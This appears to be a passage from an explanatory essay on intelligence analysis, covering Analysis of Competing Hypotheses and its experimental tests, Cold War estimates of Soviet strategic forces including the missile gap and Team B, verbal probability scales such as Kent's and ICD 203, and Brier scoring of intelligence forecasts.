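The reforms that Congress passed after the Iraq failure also made American agencies use structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures meant to make analysts lay out their reasoning and avoid mental traps. In one of these, competitive analysis, separate teams work on the same question. The best-known technique is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), devised by Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran. Smith recommends ACH for avoiding mistakes like the one over Cuba.

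*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) sets out the method's eight steps. The analyst lists all the hypotheses, then the evidence, including any that is missing, and puts them in a matrix with hypotheses as columns and items of evidence as rows. The analyst works across each row, rating how well the item fits each hypothesis, and then drops items that fit all of them equally well. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first. The analyst then checks whether the ranking depends on a few items that could be wrong, reports how likely each hypothesis is, and lists future events that would show the ranking is wrong.

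In a common version the ratings run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), and only the negative ones count. An analyst in September 1962 might have filled in the matrix like this:

| Evidence | Weapons only to defend Cuba | Missile base as well |
|---|---|---|
| Air-defense missiles arriving | 2 | 1 |
| No missile sites in the photographs | 1 | −1 |
| Soviet caution in earlier crises | 1 | −2 |
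| Total of negative ratings | 0 | −3 |

With these ratings, ACH gives the same wrong answer as the estimate. But the matrix shows that the answer depends mostly on the last row, and an analyst who questioned that row might have noticed the untested assumption about Khrushchev. In Iraq the problem came earlier. ACH can only rank hypotheses that someone has listed, and hardly anyone proposed the true one, that Saddam Hussein had given up his weapons but was unwilling to show it.

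An official text, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, called the method "surprisingly effective" and proven. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found little evidence for such claims and objected to the rule of counting only negative ratings. Under that rule, a hypothesis with four strongly supporting items of evidence and one strongly opposing item loses to one with almost no support and one mildly opposing item. Heuer's idea resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's principle that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. Mandel and colleagues point out that this principle applies to universal claims such as "all swans are white". A single report can rarely refute a claim about what one government is doing.

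Researchers tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom were randomly assigned to learn and use it. Each analyst estimated the probability that a captive belonged to each of four fictional tribes. The analysts knew the size of each tribe and how common 12 traits were in it, so the correct probabilities could be calculated, and they ranged from 0.08 to 0.46. The ACH group's answers were off by 0.26 on average and the control group's by 0.21, a difference that could be due to chance. Random answers would have been off by 0.33. The four probabilities should have added up to 1, but their sum averaged 1.77 with ACH and 1.54 without. ACH users were much better at recognizing which traits were informative, but this did not make their probabilities more accurate.

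Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the same analysts' written work. Only 3 of the 25 ACH users took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of the 25 who didn't use ACH. The method has no step for including such starting probabilities. Only 5 ACH users followed its rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis, and most of the rest weighed evidence both for and against.

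The trial arguably tested a half-day course more than ACH itself. The analysts were fairly new, averaging 14 months' experience, and the task supplied the hypotheses and ruled out lying, so it left out some of the problems that ACH is meant to help with. But agencies depend on what analysts actually do after training, and those who promote the technique should have to show that it works.

Other tests of ACH have given mixed results, with few signs that it helps experienced people. Otzipka and Volbert had 159 psychologists and psychology students play expert witnesses in a child abuse case. Those hired by the defense gave more weight to evidence against the child's statement than those hired by the prosecution side, and ACH did not significantly reduce the gap. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), neither group showed the expected bias, and the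 participants failed to apply ACH properly. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, tested 62 Dutch military analysts for confirmation bias, the habit of relying on evidence that supports a favored view. Most of the analysts did not show the bias. The standard ACH layout did not reduce it, though a matrix with the hypotheses in rows did.

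Simple arithmetic helped more in the British trial. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities so that they added up to 1, which cut the average error by 35 percent. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 percent, and averaging just two or three analysts' answers gave most of that further gain. Some of the gain came from extreme answers canceling out, since averaging random answers also reduced their error. But averaging improved the ranking of the tribes only when the answers came from real analysts.

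None of these methods deals with dependent sources. The correct answers in the British trial treat the 12 traits as independent within each tribe, although real traits such as age and social media use often go together. Dhami and colleagues argue that ACH discourages analysts from noticing such connections because it takes the evidence one row at a time. If an analyst gave each of Curveball's hundred or so reports its own row, every one would count against the hypothesis that Iraq had no mobile plants. Averaging works best when people make different mistakes. The British analysts worked alone, but analysts who all believed Curveball would have shared his error, and averaging their estimates would not have removed it.

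## Rival estimates of Soviet strategic forces, from the missile gap to Team B

A rival team that starts from a different assumption might expose an error that averaging the estimates would leave in place. For about twenty years, officials in Washington disagreed about how many long-range nuclear weapons the Soviet Union would build and what it wanted them for. The armed services and the CIA gave different figures in the late 1950s. In 1976 the government brought in outside experts, known as Team B, to challenge the official estimate.

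The table compares some of the forecasts with later American counts. Those counts were estimates too, but after 1961 analysts had satellite photographs of the launch sites.

| Forecast made | Subject | Forecast | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961 | 500 | 10–25 launchers in September 1961 |
| August 1960 | ICBM launchers in mid-1961 | CIA 150, Air Force 200, Army and Navy 50 | 10–25 in September 1961 |
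| August 1960 | ICBM launchers in mid-1963 | CIA 400, Air Force 700, Army and Navy 200 | 105–120 in October 1963 |
| September 1961 | ICBM launchers in mid-1963 | Main estimate 75–125, Air Force about 250 | 105–120 in October 1963 |
| 1964 | Medium bombers and tankers in 1970 | 290–510 | 650 in mid-1976 |
| December 1976 | Backfire bombers by early 1984 | Team B perhaps 500 | 235 in 1984 |

### The missile gap

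The agencies overestimated Soviet bombers before they overestimated Soviet missiles. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* describes a 1955 air display at which the same ten aircraft apparently flew around the reviewing stand in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20 and, allowing for planes under repair, inferred a force of up to 40. When the Soviets later cut back their bomber program, analysts presumed they had done so in favor of missiles.

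The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in the summer of 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik that October. In December, U.S. intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready for use by mid-1961 at the latest. Howard Stoertz, a CIA official who reviewed these forecasts in 1968, called this one the greatest overestimate of the series. His paper, part of the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), shows that the estimators then lowered their forecasts in small steps. In February 1960 they forecast 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. The estimates were secret, but the public learned the gist of them and compared it with the number of missiles the United States planned to build. The difference became known as the missile gap.

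The agencies had monitored the missile's test flights and photographed the test site, so they could judge its range, accuracy and warhead, but they knew very little about the size of the force. Kent wrote in February 1961 that the evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal", and that he would have preferred to give no number. He felt he had to give one because the ICBM was the only Soviet threat that the United States could not answer.

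The estimators had so little evidence of what the Soviets were building that they tried to work out what the Soviets would need. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which the State Department has since published, relied partly on such calculations. The analysts estimated how many missiles the Soviets would need to cripple the American bomber bases in a first salvo. In the next estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, dated August 1960, they admitted that the answer varied too much with the assumptions to reveal Soviet goals.

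The estimators drew up three illustrative Soviet building programs, with 200, 400 and 700 launchers by mid-1963, and the agencies judged which was closest to the truth. The Army and Navy chose the lowest, the director of central intelligence the middle one, and the Air Force the highest. The State Department and two Defense Department offices put the figure between 400 and 700.

Each agency's figure depended on what it assumed about production. According to the main text, the Soviets had probably begun making ICBMs for their troops in early 1959, though nobody had direct evidence of the rate. The Army's intelligence chief saw no sign that they had made more than their test program required. Nobody had identified missile troops in training or a launch site away from the test range, and he thought his colleagues' disregard of such "negative indications" led to overestimates. The Air Force's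 intelligence chief argued from Soviet doctrine and history that the leaders would want enough missiles to force their will on the United States or destroy it as a world power. Each figure also suited the service that gave it, since the Air Force operated America's bombers and ICBMs and the other services competed with it for money.

The weight the agencies should have given to their failure to find launch sites depended on how much of the country they had searched. If the Soviets had 20 launch complexes scattered at random over the likely areas, a search of 10 percent of those areas would miss all 20 about 12 percent of the time (0.9 to the 20th power). A search of half would miss them all about once in a million times. Stoertz recorded that the estimators refused to treat the absence of firm evidence of deployment as proof that there was none. They were right, but the absence should still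 have lowered their figures somewhat. In April 1960, an interagency group with an Army chairman had concluded that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational ICBM site.

Satellites let the agencies search a much larger area. CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* credits aerial and satellite photography with correcting the estimates. By September 1961, the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the most likely ICBM areas. In *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), they reported five confirmed or possible complexes, two of them in places nobody had suspected, and said that many suspected areas were empty. They cut their estimate of current launchers from 50–100 in June to 10–25, and Stoertz later called even the new number somewhat high.

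The estimators now thought that the Soviets had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were too cumbersome, and to wait for a better model. Soviet leaders had therefore already made the decision that determined the force of 1961, and American intelligence had not found out about it, so the force was never unknowable in Kent's sense. The new forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 was accurate. A later estimate, published by the State Department, gave 105 to 120 for October 1963. The Air Force had dissented even after seeing the photographs, and its figure of about 250 was more than twice the later count.

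All the rival estimates for mid-1961 were too high. The Army and Navy came closest, but their figure of 50 launchers was still at least twice the true number. Anyone who assumed that the truth lay within the agencies' range of 50 to 200 would have been wrong. The CIA consulted 40 missile experts from industry, universities and other parts of the government in 1958 and 1959, but this did not help because they could not supply the missing evidence. British intelligence had much the same raw material and estimated the ICBM force more accurately because its analysts made different assumptions. It did relatively poorly on Soviet medium-range missiles, for which the photographs of 1961 largely confirmed the American figures.

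### The low estimates of the 1960s

Once the agencies could count launchers, they made only small errors about the current force. They still had to judge how many missiles the Soviet leaders would want in five or ten years, which photographs could not show. The September 1961 estimate included a warning that the leaders had quite possibly not decided yet.

In 1964 the agencies saw no reason to believe that the Soviet Union wanted to match the United States in ICBMs. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had settled on an American force of 1,000. By 1967–68 the estimators conceded that the Soviets might want parity, and by 1974–75 they took seriously the possibility that the goal was superiority. A declassified estimate posted by The Black Vault, an online archive, put the Soviet force at 1,527 ICBM launchers in October 1972. The agencies had also expected the Soviets to retire most of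 their medium bombers by 1970, but the Soviets kept far more than predicted.

The estimators had two reasons to expect Soviet restraint. Every estimate of Soviet attack forces from 1962 on cited limits on what the economy could afford. The estimators also thought Moscow would be satisfied with a force large enough to retaliate after an American attack. Both arguments would have applied well to the United States, and there was little direct Soviet evidence for either.

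In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, who had led RAND's study of bomber bases in the 1950s, argued that these errors formed a pattern. The missile gap had led the public to believe that American intelligence habitually exaggerated the Soviet threat. According to the Harvard historian Richard Pipes (1986) in *Team B*, Wohlstetter published evidence that the agencies had persistently underestimated it.

One reply to Wohlstetter is that the estimates erred in both directions. Even Team B acknowledged that estimators in the 1960s had expected new medium-range missiles too soon and projected possible large deployments of missile defenses. The starting date also matters, because a series that begins in 1957 opens with huge overestimates. If the estimators assumed in 1964 that Moscow would settle for a smaller force and kept that assumption, their ten low annual forecasts reflect one mistake rather than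 ten independent ones.

Wohlstetter still had a strong point, because repeating the same mistake for years is itself a failure. In Senator Malcolm Wallop's later account, the agencies first thought that the Soviets would not build as many missiles as the United States, then that they would not go far beyond that number, and then that they would not seek decisive superiority. Each time the Soviets passed the expected limit, the estimators raised it but still assumed that the Soviets would show restraint.

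### Team B

By 1975, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had criticized the handling of Cuba in 1963, thought the agencies were underestimating Soviet weapons. In August its chairman, Admiral George Anderson, proposed to President Ford a "competitive analysis" of the evidence. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted. According to the online encyclopedia article *Team B*, he found it hard to see how an ad hoc group could be more thorough than the agencies. Colby had the CIA review its own record instead. The board's executive secretary remembered the review as so damning that Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, had to accept outside teams. Bush had accepted them by June 1976.

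Three outside panels examined Soviet air defense, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. They had the same intelligence as the agencies' own analysts, who became Team A. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1978), in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, found the two technical panels the most rewarding, because both sides listened and the outsiders contributed constructively. Pipes's panel on objectives caused nearly all the controversy, and "Team B" now usually means that panel.

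The ten members of the Team B panel were chosen because they took "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. They included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, and General Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Pipes asked whether the panel should act as judge or advocate. Officials told him to make as strong a case as he could if he disagreed with the estimate. The members had at most twelve weeks to produce their report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976, since declassified by the CIA), and they conceded that the haste had left flaws in it.

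The panel rightly started from the premise that a count of weapons means little without some view of what their owner wants. Pipes later gave the example of a man buying a knife, which means one thing if he is a chef and another if he leads a street gang. The panel thought that analysts who never stated their view of Soviet aims had attributed American aims to the Soviets, a habit called mirror-imaging. Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide and nuclear weapons as useful only for deterrence, so the estimators assumed that Soviet leaders did too.

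Pipes and his colleagues replaced this assumption with a reading of Soviet doctrine. Soviet military writers treated war as an extension of politics and discussed how to win a nuclear war. The panel argued that such texts showed real intentions, because officials in a dictatorship read their leaders' statements as orders, and leaders who said things they did not mean would confuse their own administration. It then looked for weapons and defenses that fit the doctrine, and pointed to the civil defense program, more than 700 military facilities reinforced against nuclear attack, and the growing missile force. All of this seemed to go beyond what deterrence required. The panel concluded that Soviet leaders wanted superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and it warned that the danger might peak between about 1980 and 1983.

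Team B's inference from Soviet military doctrine to Soviet intentions was weak. Officers in any country write about how to win because that is their job, and their political leaders may still regard nuclear war as a catastrophe. The panel also interpreted the evidence so that almost nothing Soviet leaders said or did in 1976 could have counted against its view. It took aggressive statements to Soviet audiences as sincere and reassuring statements to foreigners as attempts to influence them. It attributed past Soviet caution to military weakness, so it expected that caution to fade as the Soviet Union grew stronger.

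Team B's mishandling of missing evidence is clearest in its treatment of submarines. The United States relied on missile submarines that the Soviets could not find in the open ocean, and the intelligence agencies thought this was unlikely to change within ten years. Team B noted that the Soviets had spent heavily on new detection methods and found it hard to understand why no working system had appeared. It suggested that they might already have deployed one without the Americans noticing. But failing to see a system can only lower the odds that it exists, since someone might have seen a real one. The estimators of 1960 had given missing evidence too little weight, and Team B came close to treating it as evidence that the system existed. Team B more sensibly recommended that a neutral group of scientists review the Navy's closely held evidence before anyone made a firm forecast.

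The argument over the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, was closer. Most of the agencies put its unrefueled radius at about 2,800 nautical miles, while a recent CIA analysis put it at roughly 1,850 to 2,100. The CIA thought the bomber's main targets were in Europe and China. Pipes's panel pointed out that every Backfire seen so far could refuel in the air, and that the United States counted its own FB-111 as a strategic bomber despite a shorter range. The panel had a fair point about what the aircraft could do, but it was using American practice as a guide to Soviet plans, which was the habit it condemned. It admitted that the Soviets had no large tanker fleet and had practiced little refueling, but still expected perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984. The encyclopedia article gives the actual figure as 235.

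On November 5 the two teams met at CIA headquarters to criticize each other's drafts. The CIA sent junior analysts to argue against generals, former senior officials and professors, and by Pipes's account the analysts did very badly. Pipes says Team A's October draft hardly differed from earlier estimates, but that by December 2 it agreed with his panel on every essential point. He suspected that Bush had ordered the changes. Pipes had an obvious interest in this account, and he was not always careful with facts. His article says the advisory board approached President Nixon at the beginning of 1975, months after Nixon had resigned.

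The Senate committee rejected a press report that Team B had turned the estimate "around 180 degrees". The 1975 estimate, which the agencies finished before Team B existed, had already raised the question of whether Soviet leaders wanted some form of superiority. Team B probably pushed the 1976 estimate further in the direction it was already moving. Bush signed it on December 21, and five days later *The New York Times* reported on its front page that a new CIA estimate found the Soviets seeking superiority.

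### Later verdicts

The Senate committee approved of asking outsiders to review estimates but thought the choice of members for the objectives panel had determined its conclusions in advance. It also criticized Team A's discussion of Soviet objectives as too brief to be useful. Three senators added separate views. Gary Hart called the exercise cover for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought events were supporting Team B, since its view of Soviet aims had become respectable in Washington within a year. Wallop complained that the committee had criticized the procedure without asking which team was right.

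Opinion of the Team B report was still unsettled inside the CIA in early 1977. A draft memorandum, CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), considered whether the agency should revere the report, discard it or treat it as a useful but unsteady step forward. Pipes, who joined the National Security Council staff in 1981, had no doubt of the report's value. He judged the estimates written after 1976 better in every respect than those his panel had criticized, and wrote that the later estimates had a major influence on defense policy under President Reagan.

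Critics agreed that the exercise had influenced policy, and they worried about that influence. Anne Cahn and John Prados asked in *Team B: The Trillion Dollar Experiment* (1993) whether the outside experts had contributed to the military buildup of the 1980s. Raymond Garthoff, a historian of Soviet-American relations, wrote after most of the records were released that virtually all of the panel's criticisms had proved wrong. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still defends Team B for exposing mirror-imaging, which it says continues to distort American assessments.

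The panel's criticism of the agencies' method was better than its own forecasts. The agencies had failed to state and test their view of Soviet aims, just as they had failed to test their view of Khrushchev in 1962. But the panel replaced one untested view with another. For example, a source who had seen the 1970 Soviet budget reported military spending at twice the American estimate. The panel rightly called the American estimate a gross error, and took the higher figure as further proof that the military came first and that the civilian economy would not hold back strategic forces. But satellites had already counted the missiles. If the same number of missiles cost twice as much, the Soviet economy was carrying a heavier burden than anyone had thought, which was a reason to expect limits sooner.

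### What competitive analysis needs

The senators disagreed about how to choose a rival team. The committee wanted panels that represented a broad range of opinion. Moynihan replied that the purpose was to find out why past estimates had been too low, so it made sense to pick people who had disputed them. By the same logic, he wrote, a Team B in 1962 might have consisted of skeptics about the missile gap. But those skeptics would probably have pushed the estimates down just before the Soviets began a large buildup. The direction of past errors is a poor guide to the next one, so a team chosen to correct them may make the next error worse.

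A one-sided team can be useful if other teams argue for the other serious positions and someone with no stake in the answer chooses all the teams. In 1976 only one side had a team of advocates, and no outside panel argued that the agencies were too pessimistic. Team A's analysts held a wide range of views, came from agencies that often disagreed, and had to produce a single estimate covering all Soviet strategic forces.

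The teams also have to answer the same question. The agencies did this better in 1960, when each gave a number of launchers for the same dates. Satellites soon showed that all the numbers were too high and that the Army's and Navy's were closest. Pipes's panel spent much of its effort on old estimates, although the advisory board and Bush had agreed that it would produce alternatives to parts of the new one. The panel stated that it was not writing a full counterpart to the official estimate or judging whether the Soviets would succeed. Readers could therefore find both documents persuasive without learning which forecasts they would have to reject if they sided with one.

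Finally, someone has to decide who made the better case. Wallop rightly argued that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is accurate, but nobody in 1976 was in a good position to judge between the teams. The advisory board heard both, and it had asked for the exercise because it already thought the estimates were too low. Bush was responsible for Team A's work and had also approved Team B.

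A neutral judge could have made each side say what it expected to see if it was right, even though the judge could not have settled what Soviet leaders wanted. The Backfire bomber would have been a good place to start. If the Soviets meant to use it against the United States, they would need many more tankers, and Pipes's panel thought they could get them quickly by adapting a transport plane. The judge could have asked both teams how many tankers they expected by 1980, and the intelligence agencies could have counted them.

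## Stating probabilities and scoring estimates

Nobody can score two rival forecasts unless each team has said how likely it thinks an outcome is, in words that everyone reads the same way. Kent discovered early on that his own office wasn't doing this. In March 1951 the agencies issued an estimate that called a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds he had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

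Kent then asked the other members of his board, who had all worked on the text and agreed to it, what odds they had in mind. As he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability*, their answers were spread between about 20 percent and 80 percent. The office had been issuing estimates for five months, and he wondered whether its members had really agreed on any of them.

Ten years later a similar misunderstanding may have helped cause the Bay of Pigs disaster. According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave a force of Cuban exiles about a 30 percent chance of toppling Castro. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favorable.

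### Kent's scale and its successors

Kent and Maxwell Foster, a lawyer on the board, set out to fix the vocabulary. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, but saw that their evidence could never support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and settled on five bands. "Probable", for example, meant 75 percent, give or take about 12 percentage points. They reserved "possible" for important things that were neither certain nor impossible and to which nobody could attach odds. They ruled out adding an adjective to it, as in "serious possibility".

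Some colleagues ignored the chart and some laughed at it. Kent called his more thoughtful opponents "poets". One of them told him he was using artificial definitions to give language a bogus precision. Kent conceded that the poets had one strong argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully a writer chooses the word. He gave up on printing the chart in every estimate and tried to persuade his colleagues one at a time.

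In 1964 the CIA's in-house journal published *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, in which Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what odds they attached to 41 expressions. He counted a consensus if at least 70 percent of answers fell within 10 points of the most common one. "Almost certainly" and "probably" passed easily. "Possibly", "we believe" and "might" failed, and so did "serious possibility", which analysts placed anywhere from about 25 to 95 percent. The survey was informal, but it suggests that the poets were right about many of the expressions, though not the most common ones.

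The current American scale is in ICD 203, the directive on analytic standards. The table compares its percentage ranges with Kent's and with those on which Wark found a consensus.

| Term | Kent | Wark | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99 | 80–100 | 95–99 |
| Very or highly likely | Same as "almost certain" | 75–95 | 80–95 |
| Likely, probable | 63–87 | 60–80 | 55–80 |
| Roughly even chance | 40–60 | No figure | 45–55 |
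| Unlikely | 20–40 | 10–30 | 20–45 |
| Very unlikely | No separate band | No figure | 5–20 |
| Almost no chance | 2–12 | No figure | 1–5 |

An analyst who follows ICD 203 can describe a 40 percent chance as "unlikely", but most of Wark's respondents would have taken the word to mean about 20 percent. Kent had noticed the same problem. A 30 percent chance of something serious deserves attention, but a reader who sees "unlikely" may stop worrying about it. Printing the number beside the word would prevent this misreading.

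Some practitioners find even seven bands too many. A writer in The Cipher Brief, an online national security publication, recalls debates over whether something was "likely" or "very likely". The writer thinks it would have been enough to tell the customer that it was "likely, and more than probable", although ICD 203 gives "likely" and "probable" the same meaning.

### Probability and confidence

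Probability describes the event. Analytic confidence describes the basis for the judgment, including how much evidence there is, how good it is and how well the analysts understand the subject. Suppose they are asked whether a country will test a missile in the next three months:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Likely (75 percent)** | The country has tested in 30 of the last 40 quarters, and nothing about its program has changed. | One new informant, whose story nobody can check, says the army plans a test. |
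| **Unlikely (10 percent)** | The country has tested in 4 of the last 40 quarters, and nothing about its program has changed. | A new government has just taken over, and analysts know only that similar countries seldom test. |

A minister who hears "75 percent" should treat the two cases in the top row differently. Waiting for more intelligence is unlikely to change the figure much in the first case, but in the second the next report could move it to 30 or 95 percent, so it may be worth collecting more before acting.

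Probability and confidence are separate ratings, but they are not fully independent. The National Intelligence University gives the example of analysts who write that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and that they have low confidence in this judgment. That makes no sense, because evidence poor enough to warrant low confidence can't justify near certainty.

American agencies have struggled to keep confidence ratings separate from probability ratings. The 2007 version of ICD 203 told analysts to state their confidence but didn't define it, and agencies used different criteria. Senior readers complained that they couldn't tell what the ratings meant. The 2015 rule about separate sentences was meant to fix this, but the confusion continued. In a 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, the CIA and FBI had high confidence that Vladimir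 Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had moderate confidence. Friedman and colleagues point out that the key judgments used none of the probability terms in the document's own glossary. A reader couldn't tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less likely or only thought the evidence was weaker.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)², or 0.64, if it doesn't. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25. Some researchers add the squared errors for the event and its absence, which doubles every score. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), a study of forecasting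 skill, uses that version, so its scores run from 0 to 2.

An analyst gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. Suppose she believes an event is 80 percent likely. If she says so, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she exaggerates and says 100 percent, or plays safe and says 60 percent, her expected score is 0.20, which is worse.

Scores depend on the difficulty of the questions as well as on skill. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) compares forecasting a coin toss with forecasting whether the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace. The best possible forecast for the coin is 1/2, which scores 0.25. The best for the ace is 1/13, which scores 0.071 on average (the paper prints 0.077, apparently a slip). The scores differ because the card question is easier, even though the two forecasters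 are equally skilled.

Two separate abilities, calibration and discrimination, affect the score. Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so that about 70 percent of the events they give a 70 percent chance happen. Discrimination is the ability to give different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't. A weather forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains one day in ten, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

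Take an analyst who forecasts 100 events, of which 50 happen. She gives 50 of them a 70 percent chance, and 45 of those happen. She gives the other 50 a 30 percent chance, and 5 of those happen. Her Brier score breaks down into three parts:

- **Uncertainty in the questions:** half the events happened, so this is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the score she would get by saying 50 percent every time.
- **Discrimination:** her two groups came true 90 and 10 percent of the time, each 0.4 away from the overall rate of 0.5. This improves her score by 0.4², or 0.16.
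- **Calibration error:** each stated probability was 0.2 away from the true frequency, which costs her 0.2², or 0.04.

Her score is 0.25 − 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.13. She is underconfident, because her probabilities are more cautious than her ability to separate the events warrants. If she had said 90 and 10 percent, she would have scored 0.09 with the same knowledge.

### How accurate are intelligence forecasts?

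Alan Barnes ran the Middle East and Africa division of the Canadian government's strategic assessment unit. He had his analysts record a numerical probability for each verbal forecast, partly to remind them what the words were supposed to mean, as his co-author, the psychologist David Mandel, explained in Policy Options. Readers of the finished reports never saw the numbers.

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 of these forecasts, which 15 analysts had made between 2005 and 2011. Outside experts judged what had happened. The average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the overall rate at which the events happened. About 94 percent of the forecasts gave what actually happened a better than even chance. Calibration was good, and most of the remaining error came from underconfidence, which was worse on hard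 questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers.

The average score could be misleadingly good if the analysts picked easy questions or the researchers dropped awkward ones. The researchers left out forecasts with words like "could" or "might", which had no number, and about a fifth of the numbered forecasts, because the outcome was ambiguous. Under cautious assumptions, the average score rose only to 0.097 when they put the first group back, and only to 0.090 when they put the second back.

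Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, extended the work to 3,622 forecasts. They could code only 2,013 of them, this time by translating the analysts' words into numbers. They again found good calibration, good discrimination and underconfidence. Forecasts in the key judgments were as good as the rest, which counts against the idea that trivial predictions had inflated the results. The findings still come from one country's strategic analysts, and most of the 2014 forecasts looked ahead a year or less.

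The American evidence is much thinner. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) scored ten documents, only two of which were NIEs. Reviewers inferred a probability from the wording of each forecast, and experts who hadn't seen the forecasts judged the outcomes. Of 34 events that the reviewers put at about 80 percent, 28 happened, but overall the forecasts were slightly overconfident.

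Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence, but if events that analysts call 75 percent likely happen 90 percent of the time, policymakers will hesitate when they needn't. Training may make this worse, since *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that it warns analysts about overconfidence and almost ignores underconfidence. An agency that scores its forecasts can correct for the problem. Mandel and Barnes changed analysts' 75 percent forecasts to 90 percent and their 90 percent forecasts to 100 percent, with similar changes at the low end, and cut the average gap between forecast and frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They derived and tested this correction on the same forecasts, and warned other agencies not to copy it without studying their own records. The correction would also make the agency present as certain some things that its analysts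 doubted.

### What rounding to words costs

Analysts often defend verbal scales by questioning whether the difference between 60 and 70 percent means anything when both are gut feelings. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that the US intelligence agencies' research arm sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The 1,832 participants, mostly volunteers from outside government, gave numerical probabilities on 380 questions. The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a probability band and scored it again. If the extra detail was noise, rounding should not have made the scores worse.

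The table gives the median increase in the Brier score across questions. "Superforecasters" were the top 2 percent of participants in each year. Three bands correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, which readers often take as probabilities. Two bands correspond to phrases like "we judge", which convey only that something is more likely than not.

| | ICD 203's seven bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
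|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

This is strong evidence against "we judge" and against using confidence levels to convey probability. It is weaker evidence against the ICD 203 scale, which made most forecasters only slightly less accurate. The percentages for superforecasters are large partly because their scores are so small. A forecast of 99 percent for an event that happens scores 0.0001. Rounded to 93 percent, it scores about 0.005, which is about fifty times worse but still excellent. But if the event is a reactor running safely for a year, 93 percent implies a 7 percent chance of an accident instead of 1 percent, so a difference that barely affects an average score can matter greatly to a decision.

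The test probably understates how much accuracy is lost by using words instead of numbers, because it assumes that every reader takes a phrase to mean the middle of its band, and Wark's survey showed that they don't. But the average forecast was for only 76 days ahead, so the result may not apply to estimates covering several years. Practice, teamwork and an hour's training were all associated with more informative detail in the forecasts, while education and numeracy made little difference once the researchers allowed for overall accuracy.

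### The case for routine scoring

Mandel and Irwin (2021) found in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organizations still don't track the accuracy of their forecasts. Friedman and Zeckhauser think they should, and answer the usual objections.

Probabilistic forecasts can be scored by the hundreds because luck tends to even out over that many. Analysts object that such a forecast can never be right or wrong, but that is true only of a single forecast. A related objection is that every intelligence question is unique, so pooling them is meaningless. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that pooling is meant to measure the analysts, not the events, and that agencies need to know how good their analysts' judgment is precisely because past frequencies can't answer unique questions.

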